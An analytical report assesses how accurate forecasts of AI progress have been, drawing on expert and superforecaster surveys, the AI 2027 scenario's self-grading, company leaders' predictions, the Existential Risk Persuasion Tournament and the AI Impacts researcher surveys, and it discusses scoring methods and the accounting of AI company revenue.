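The programming result looks as bad but rests on very few problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. A reader commented on the institute's post that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% was equivalent to about two. Their forecast was too slow, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence that it was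 four years too slow. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the best score by the end of 2025, which is stronger evidence that the experts underestimated progress.

The task-length forecasts became outdated while panellists were still answering. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task length METR had measured at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR put the figure for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. That was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months still to go. Todd had forecast six hours, which in October still seemed about right.

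The error arose partly because published results lagged behind what companies could already do, so panellists began their forecasts from a model that was no longer the best. A forecaster working only from public scores should probably assume that the best existing models already score higher.

An old baseline can also make forecasters seem to have underestimated growth when they overestimated it. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the outcome was 5.7%. The panel had seen a starting value of 2% for 2024, so 4% meant doubling. The researchers who produced the 2% figure later revised their estimates, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from the same series, AI use grew by a factor of only 1.4, so panellists overestimated its growth even though they underestimated its level.

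Todd says he underestimated the pace of progress mostly because of his choice of trend. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. His choice was reasonable given the evidence available, and the same choice made Cotra's January forecast of task length too low.

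### The correction to OpenAI's revenue

The revenue comparison needs rechecking because news outlets corrected their figures for OpenAI two weeks before Todd's article appeared. In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI's own accounting gave $50 billion. The larger figure was meant to match Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two companies. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales.

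The correction does not change the comparison, because Todd's total does not depend on the $70 billion figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) had put the two companies' total at $105 billion in August, combining just over $40 billion for OpenAI, by OpenAI's own accounting, with $65 billion for Anthropic.

The total still mixes two accounting methods, which matters more. Counting partner sales in full for both companies gives about $135 billion, using the autumn figure for OpenAI and the July figure for Anthropic. Nobody has published Anthropic's revenue on OpenAI's method. Cloud providers take $20 billion of OpenAI's $70 billion total. If they take the same proportion of Anthropic's $65 billion, about $46 billion is left, and adding OpenAI's remaining $50 billion gives $96 billion. That is slightly above the superforecasters' $90 billion, with nearly three months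 of the year left. The superforecasters were too low, but by how much depends heavily on the accounting method.

The companies had also been too cautious. *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* reported in mid-2025 that Anthropic was on course to easily beat its base-case projection of $2 billion for that year. Simple extrapolation did better in one case, when Epoch AI extended both companies' growth rates and found that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI around the middle of 2026. By August Anthropic was well ahead on reported revenue, and it would still have been ahead after the adjustment above.

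### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

*AI 2027* forecast unusually fast progress, so its results are a good test of whether forecasters in general expected progress to be too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 100% means that progress matched the scenario and 50% means that it was half as fast. For example, the leading companies' valuations in the scenario rose from about $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, taking about six months instead of two, so its pace was about a third.

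Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, during 2027. That is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the transition would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives August 2027 to the end of 2028.

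These dates assume a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and in February their model put the same events between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The overall pace also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average their predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. The mean pace across all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gives 58–66%. If seven computing predictions were at 100% and one coding prediction at 40%, for example, the average would be 92.5% by prediction but 70% by category. They used categories because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it, which is a sound reason.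 Their choice also made their own scenario look less accurate, which somewhat reduces the concern that they graded themselves generously.

Accuracy varied widely between individual predictions. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew at 104% of the pace the authors had meant to show, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. AI's contribution to software research was behind schedule, mainly because the authors later decided they had overestimated it in early 2025, another mistake about the starting point.

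They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, but those are weaker evidence. They admit that a passage about how companies train AI to follow instructions was already true when they published it. They clearly overestimated the distance between competitors. The scenario's leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while they estimate the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

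*AI 2027* overestimated the speed of progress in 2025, which was 65–75% of the predicted pace. That is still a respectable result, because the scenario used its authors' most likely year rather than their later medians.

### The *State of AI Report*

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research, business and policy, has the longest yearly record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partly right predictions get half credit. The 2025 predictions did worse than those from most other years, with two right, five partly right and three wrong.

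Many of the predictions name a particular company, amount or deadline and would rarely come true by chance, so a 48% hit rate is not equivalent to random guessing. But the report gives no probabilities. Its forecasters could have expected 48% of the predictions to come true, or 90%, so nobody can check their calibration or calculate a Brier score.

Their results varied by subject. In an analysis of the editions up to 2024, predictions about what AI companies would build and sell scored 75% with half credit, and those about research scored 63%. Predictions about geopolitics and investment scored 38%, though there were only four of each. The predictions that missed were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, the writers predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2024, but spending later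 reached that level.

Self-grading is a weakness here too, mostly because of the "partial" grade. The writers reduce the problem by leaving old predictions unedited and publishing a reason for every grade, so readers who find the grading generous can redo it themselves.

### Predictions by company leaders

Leaders of AI companies often predict milestones too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 prominent predictions, five of which had a verdict by August 2026. One came true when AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The other four were wrong, and company leaders made three of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents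 would join the workforce in 2025.

The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its hit rate of one in five is not a fair measure of company leaders in general. Its verdicts are also debatable. It counts Altman's prediction about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had written that AIs in 2025 would function more like employees, graded their own statement "fairly accurate". Careful graders can disagree here because neither prediction included a test for whether it had come true. Amodei's prediction was wrong about code in general, but appliedAI reported in 2026 that AI was writing about 90% of the code at Anthropic.

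A prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came much closer. In January 2025, he said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and gave a timeline of "a year or year and a half". The problem was later revealed to be Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In September 2026, about two months after the end of that period, the rival company OpenAI published an AI solution to it.

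Most other forecasters expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) found that LEAP's experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. Todd gave 7%. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. A single miss doesn't refute a 10% forecast, and some panellists gave low numbers partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. They thought that even a correct proof might come too late to count. Neither point justifies the surveyed researchers' much later median date.

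Todd suggests a rule of thumb that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will probably take six to 18. Hassabis's and Amodei's predictions roughly fit, if Amodei's is read as being about Anthropic, but Musk's does not. The rule can't yet be applied to their boldest predictions, which matter most for long-range planning and put human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

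### Which group to believe

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The gap between experts and the public is well supported. On FrontierMath, for example, the experts' 2030 forecast was 25 points higher than the public's and much closer to the truth.

A planner would gain little by replacing experts with superforecasters, or the reverse. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups mostly agreed, with experts expecting a little more progress where they differed. By spring 2026, however, the superforecasters' median for task length was slightly higher than the experts'. Both groups had also underestimated progress on benchmarks in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

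The difference between LEAP and AI Digest's respondents is larger. AI Digest's respondents correctly expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, one of LEAP's more optimistic members, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. AI Digest's respondents had chosen to take part because they followed AI closely, and many believed progress would be fast. That belief helped them forecast benchmarks in 2025, though it may have contributed to their overestimates of public concern. They would probably have done worse than LEAP in a year of slow progress.

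Company leaders know about unreleased models, which gives them an advantage in forecasting the next few months. They also benefit when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Their statements are most useful when they are about a specific project inside their own company, as Hassabis's was, and least useful when they are about the whole economy.

### Was nearly everyone too slow?

Todd's claim holds for capabilities and revenue in 2026, but not for everything. AI Digest's respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of 2025 by a third or more. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

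The low forecasts are also less independent than they look. Results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and task length all rose because the same new models were better than expected. A panel that forecast slower progress would be wrong on all three at once, which is closer to one error than three. A ministry that averages many AI forecasts therefore can't count on the errors cancelling out.

The timing of Todd's scoring also makes the errors look more one-sided than they may be. When a question asks for the best score by the end of 2026, a result in April can prove that a forecast was too low, but nobody can know that it was too high until the year ends, because AI could still reach the predicted score. Anyone who scores such forecasts in October will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if overestimates are just as common. The timing can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath.

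## How accurate forecasts three to five years ahead have been

Few people made checkable predictions about AI in 2021 or 2022, so there is little evidence of how accurate forecasts three to five years ahead have been. The best evidence comes from a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller contest in 2021. Most of the questions answered so far were about events two to four years ahead.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

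The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to find out whether people who disagreed about catastrophic risks could persuade one another, and whether good short-range forecasters hold different views about the distant future. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such risks badly, because forecasters wait too long to learn how accurate they were, and near-term events that stand in for distant ones are hard to find.

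The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, and the institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to AI doing as well as it did:

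| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The three benchmark questions were about 2024, roughly two years ahead, and the Olympiad result came about three years after the tournament opened.

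How bad these forecasts were depends on how closely the four outcomes are linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But they weren't independent, because better language models raised all four results. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which the experts put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at only 2.3%, so even on this generous assumption the superforecasters were badly surprised.

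On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

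In all these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. That made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The climate results suggest that the experts may have done better on AI because they were more optimistic about their own field, rather than because they understood it better. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate.

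### Why simple rules did so well

Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two rules that require no judgement, one assuming that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued.

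Suppose forecasters must estimate the chance that another country will test a nuclear weapon within three years. The "no change" rule puts that chance at zero. A forecaster who says 5% will score slightly worse than the rule nearly every time, even if 5% is exactly right, and much better in the rare case that a test happens. A set of 38 questions over three years may include no such event, so the rule's good score is a poor reason to use it for disaster planning.

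Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average participant ahead of about 84% of the others. There is weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

Taking the median of several forecasts helps when some are too high and others too low. Suppose five people forecast a price that turns out to be $5. If they say $2, $4, $5.50, $7 and $9, their average error is $2.10, but the median is wrong by only 50 cents. If they all guess too low and say $2, $2.50, $3, $3.50 and $4, their average error is $2 and the median is also wrong by $2. The AI forecasts were closer to the second case, since most participants expected slower progress than occurred.

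### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, so the questions were the same for each year. When they made their forecasts, the best score on MATH was 6.9%.

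| Date | Distance | MATH forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | About 1 year | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | About 2 years | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | About 3 years | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | About 4 years | 52% | At least 94.8% |

The last two scores are minimums because a record can't fall. The 94.8% is the best score by the start of 2025, according to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021).

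The forecasters expected AI to take nearly four years to reach 50%, but it took less than 11 months. Most of their error came from that early jump. Their forecast of the odds of a right answer was too low by a factor of about 7 after one year and at least 17 after four. If they had instead underestimated a steady growth rate, the factor of 7 would have compounded to about 2,400 after four years. Over the last three of those years, the odds grew at least 18-fold, compared with the roughly 7-fold growth they expected.

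The first-year forecast of 12.7% was too low only because Google published the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. Their four-year forecast would still have been far too low.

The forecasters did badly on MATH, but the simple rules would have done much worse. The best score had barely moved between January and August 2021, so both "no change" and trend extrapolation would have predicted about 7% for 2025. The rules' success in the XPT is therefore not a reason to rely on them for a new benchmark with hardly any past results.

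On MMLU, where the best score in 2021 was 44%, the forecast for June 2022 was 57.1% and the outcome was 67.5%. The Hypermind forecasters later raised their numbers, and in July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt thought this was too low because combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the outcome was 86.4%. By 2025 the best models scored above 90%, so MMLU was nearly saturated.

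Forecasters were more accurate on the other two benchmarks in the first year. They predicted 73.0% on a test of recognising actions in videos, and the best score was 75.3%. They predicted 70.4% on a test of recognising images altered to fool AI, and the outcome was 66.6%. This was the only one of the four benchmarks on which progress was slower than they expected.

The forecasters had little to gain from working hard, since prizes averaged about $20 a question, and Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities on some questions. But these problems can't explain the whole error. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety didn't face the software limits, yet it gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50.3% in 2026, a score AI reached in June 2022.

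After this surprise, some forecasters adjusted well. In July 2022, Steinhardt made new predictions for June 2023. The actual MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Others adjusted more slowly. In the XPT's first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts by the final round.

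### Metaculus's early AI questions

Metaculus has asked more questions about AI, but in an early count of its resolved yes-or-no questions, only one had a crowd forecast made at least three years before the answer was known. Thirteen had a forecast at least a year before, and 21 at least six months before. The crowd's average Brier scores were 0.240 at six months, 0.254 at one year and 0.292 at three years, no real improvement on answering 50% every time.

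Metaculus also calculated its own prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records. It scored 0.119, 0.107 and 0.007. On the single three-year question, the crowd's probability was 54 percentage points from the outcome and the weighted prediction was 8 points away, but one question can't show which method is better three years ahead.

Open Philanthropy's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covers 111 questions that the grantmaker commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to over six years. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Accuracy was about the same on questions less than a year ahead as on those about two years ahead. However, the longer-range questions may have been easier, since niplav found that such questions tend to be.

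Forecasters in this tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors offset each other, so the forecasts overall were neither too high nor too low. When forecasters overestimated something, they often did so by a lot. For a well-calibrated group, four outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles of its forecasts for every one below the 10th. Here, more outcomes fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th.

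About 70% of these forecasts beat treating every allowed value as equally likely. But even with prize money on offer, they scored worse on average than forecasts for all Metaculus questions about quantities (0.70 versus 2.17). Open Philanthropy suggests that the questions may have been harder or that forecasters put less effort into them.

### Direction, speed and the choice of measure

Forecasters rarely got the direction of AI progress wrong, and their main error was in predicting its speed. They underestimated progress on most benchmarks but overestimated computing power, paper counts and advances in climate technology.

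The difference between capability and deployment may explain part of this pattern. An AI company can set a new record with one model, while a carbon-capture company has to build machines and find someone to pay for every tonne. But spending on AI doesn't fit the pattern. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, pointed out in 2023 that both XPT groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Training a single model has since cost more than $1 billion.

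That mistake came largely from expecting training costs to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters' answers implied growth of 6–11% a year and the experts' 6–20%, while Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 34% to 91%. Over eight years, spending grows 2.3-fold at 11% a year and about tenfold at 34%. Discussion seems to have made the experts less accurate, since they began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and then lowered them, according to a reader who looked up the tournament's results.

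Even a correct forecast may be of little use if it predicts the wrong measure. Open Philanthropy notes that some of its questions about computing power concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and in some cases lack the chips used for AI. Its counts of new papers over six months may also have depended more on conference deadlines than on research progress.

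Benchmark results also depend on which methods count. The 69.6% MATH score for June 2023 left out a method that would have added about ten points, because its developers had used training data that the rules excluded. Within weeks, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%, and readers of Steinhardt's results argued about whether that should count. Someone who wants to know whether AI can solve a problem in an office would probably count it, because office computers can run code.

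The Olympiad gold medal was weak evidence of a sudden advance in AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI could already solve easy and medium problems of this kind before July 2025, and that the new systems failed on the one "brutal" problem. Winning gold therefore depended partly on how many hard problems the organisers set that year. The XPT forecasters still deserve criticism for giving gold such a low probability.

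### Choosing long-range forecasters

A government can't wait ten years to find out who forecasts well ten years ahead, so one option is to score people on questions about the next year or two and trust the best of them about the next decade. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown how to use such results to judge longer-range forecasts.

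The XPT results give little support to the idea that choosing the best short-range forecasters would settle the argument about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on several long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. As a group, the most accurate participants did not clearly differ from the least accurate in their views on the chance of catastrophe by 2100.

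This finding concerns only how short-range accuracy relates to long-range beliefs, because nobody can yet measure the accuracy of participants' forecasts for 2100. Good short-range forecasters might still be more accurate than others when forecasting ten years ahead.

The test could also have missed a modest link. Scores on 38 questions depend heavily on luck, which weakens any measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. That is roughly the smallest correlation that a study of 169 people can distinguish from chance.

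A one-year record is still useful for excluding weak forecasters. The educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, at about the 3rd percentile. But among competent forecasters, these scores do little to help a ministry choose between one who expects AGI by 2030 and one who expects it in 2060. The ministry would learn more by asking each forecaster what they expect to see in the next three years if their AGI forecast is right.

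### Questions due in 2030

The next XPT questions will resolve in 2030, about eight years after participants answered them. They will give the first direct evidence from the tournament of whether people who did well at two or three years also do well at eight. The questions include:

- **AGI:** whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
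- **AI and the economy:** American spending on computer research, the share of US GDP from software and information services, and the proportion of people in OECD countries who are working or looking for work.
- **Climate:** global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon captured from the air, and the share of electricity from sun and wind.
- **Global risks:** the use of nuclear weapons, and the number of international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

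The AGI question has a clear answer, but it depends on one person's judgement, which makes it even more fragile than LEAP's panel vote. The answers to the economic questions will be harder to dispute, though many things besides AI affect them.

The forecasts of disaster will be the least useful for judging accuracy. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance of causing human extinction, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. If no catastrophe happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance will have a Brier score of 0.0001, and the superforecasters' score will be almost zero. The difference is too small to show who understood the risk better, even though one estimate was a hundred times the other.

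## How accurate forecasts seven to ten years ahead have been

Two sets of AI forecasts are old enough to check at seven to ten years. The first consists of scattered public predictions that well-known researchers have made since the 1950s. The second comes from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, whose ten-year forecasts came due in 2026.

### Early predictions

In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about 30 years late. The theorem is harder to date, because Simon and Newell didn't say what would count as important. One candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996.

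Later predictions were bolder. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

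Such famous failures are a poor sample of forecasts. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala sought a better one by collecting 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They concluded that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had failed.

Armstrong and Sotala could compare only the dates that experts and non-experts predicted, not how accurate they were, because most of those dates still lay in the future. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that experts are no more accurate than anyone else, though people often cite it as proof of this. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also cautions that errors in the analysis put the match between the two groups in doubt. If the match does hold, it is only weak evidence against expertise, because non-experts may have taken their dates from experts.

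AI Impacts thinks published forecasts tend to be too early, for two reasons. Optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, which it guesses makes the median around two decades earlier, and people are more likely to announce a near date than a distant one, which makes it earlier by less than another decade. Surveying a whole field avoids most of the second problem but not the first.

### The 2016 survey

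Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, sent a survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers, 352 replied. The survey included 32 milestones, from beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds to proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and at least 24 people gave forecasts for each one. Some gave the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, while others gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed years.

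A milestone counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to try. This definition keeps commercial decisions out of the forecast, but it makes it hard to show that a forecast was wrong, because nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) compares the first group's answers with what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. It allows for the extra year in the definition, and so tests the forecasts at five and a half years. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine of the 32 milestones would have been reached by then, and ten had been.

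Two versions of Levermore's article, with the same date, give different Brier scores, 0.19 and 0.21, without explanation. 0.21 is the better figure to use because applying the scoring method to all 32 rows of Levermore's table of forecasts and outcomes gives that result. Six milestones that happened despite a forecast of only about 10% account for about 70% of the total error. Levermore worried that rounding each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90% had been unfair to the researchers, but interpolating linearly between those points gives 0.22, so the rounding makes little difference.

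A score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% to every question. The score got worse in both versions when Levermore moved every date 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer, which suggests that the researchers judged the overall pace well.

The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Levermore found that randomly shuffling the dates among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But that was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance, which was the researchers' own average, would have scored better still, at about 0.22, so the detail in their forecasts added almost nothing. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly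 in games and robotics.

A few months later, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked whether each of the same milestones had come before or after its median forecast date. Six had come early and six late, and the rest were on time or not yet due. Alexander called this accuracy "mind-boggling" and singled out the forecast that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

That match depends on which answers are used. Respondents who gave years put the date for essays at 2023, but when Grace and colleagues combined their answers with those of respondents who gave probabilities, the published forecast was 2026. Grading the outcomes also took judgement. Alexander's two tables differ on whether AI had matched people at transcribing speech, and Levermore did not yet count the essay milestone as met.

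### Ten years on

Among respondents who gave years, 28 of the 32 milestones had a median date no later than 2026. (With both groups combined, the researchers expected 20 within ten years.) This is what the two graders recorded for each:

| Record by 2023 | Milestones, with median date |
|---|---|
| Reached at least four years early | Writing simple Python code, transcribing speech, rebuilding a scene from video, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining its own moves in a game (all 2026) |
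| Reached within about a year of the median | Winning at poker (2019), grouping unfamiliar objects (2020), sorting very long lists (2021), answering simple factual questions (2021), writing a history essay (2023) |
| Due by 2023 but not reached | Angry Birds (2020), StarCraft (2021), learning Atari games in 20 minutes (2021), folding laundry (2021), telephone banking (2022), translating as well as a fluent amateur (2023) |
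| Due from 2024 to 2026 and not reached by 2023 | Recognising an object from one picture (2024), mastering Go from as few games as a person plays (2024), translating a language learned from subtitled films, reading aloud like a person, playing an unfamiliar game, beating professionals at every Atari game, outrunning people over 5 km, building any Lego set, writing a Top 40 song, imitating a Taylor Swift song, working out the physics of a virtual world (all 2026) |

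The 17 milestones in the last two rows need to be graded again, because AI has since become much better at translation and speech and has probably reached some of them. The researchers' probabilities for 2026 add up to about 18 of the 32 milestones. At least 12 have been reached, counting the 11 in the first two rows and the proof of publishable theorems, which the researchers had not expected until 2066. They predicted the overall pace correctly if about six more milestones were reached between 2023 and 2026.

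The researchers' most confident forecasts look less accurate. They gave nine milestones at least a 90% chance by 2026, and a well-calibrated group should miss about one of those. By 2023 AI had reached four, but not Angry Birds, StarCraft, the quick Atari games, laundry or telephone banking. Some of these may count as feasible only because a large laboratory could do them if it chose to, and few laboratories have much to gain from winning at Angry Birds. Telephone banking is different because banks would pay for it.

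### The same questions in 2022

The researchers' forecasts did well in 2016, but they did not repeat those results in 2022. That summer, Katja Grace put the same questions to a new group drawn from the same two conferences. Alexander judged in 2023 that nine milestones had come earlier than this group expected and none had come late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

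Some of these milestones had already happened. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for winning at poker was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about the past and thought the question meant something harder. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

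Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that sounds right. They say a problem that seems hard but not hopeless is "about six years away" in 2016, and say the same in 2022. If it is solved in 2023, the first forecast looks accurate and the second looks wrong, although both groups answered in the same way. The survey forecasts partly fit this explanation. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved back by three years. It would have moved back by six if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

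So the accuracy of the 2016 survey was at least partly due to luck. A planner who checked it in 2022, was impressed and trusted the new forecasts would have been proved wrong within months.

### Median dates that move

The most quoted result of these surveys is the median date for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other researchers have asked about similar ideas. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), cite a poll of 35 people at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey from late 2019 about machines that can do all, or almost all, tasks that people can do. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the later AI Impacts results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

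| Year of survey | Median date | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2050 | 39 years |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |

The forecast date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered six conferences instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had much effect.

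The jump is hard to interpret because forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the 32 milestone forecasts, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Machines can't do every task until they can do each one, so a forecaster who based the overall date on the individual tasks would need a reason to move it by 13 years. Respondents may have become more confident about the many tasks that weren't on the list. They may also have had no worked-out view of the overall date, so that a year of exciting news was enough to change their answer.

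Respondents in 2016 already held these views loosely. Those who had taken their first degrees in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had taken them in North America expected it in 74. Every regional group expected the automation of AI research itself in 2096 or later. The AI Futures Project now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

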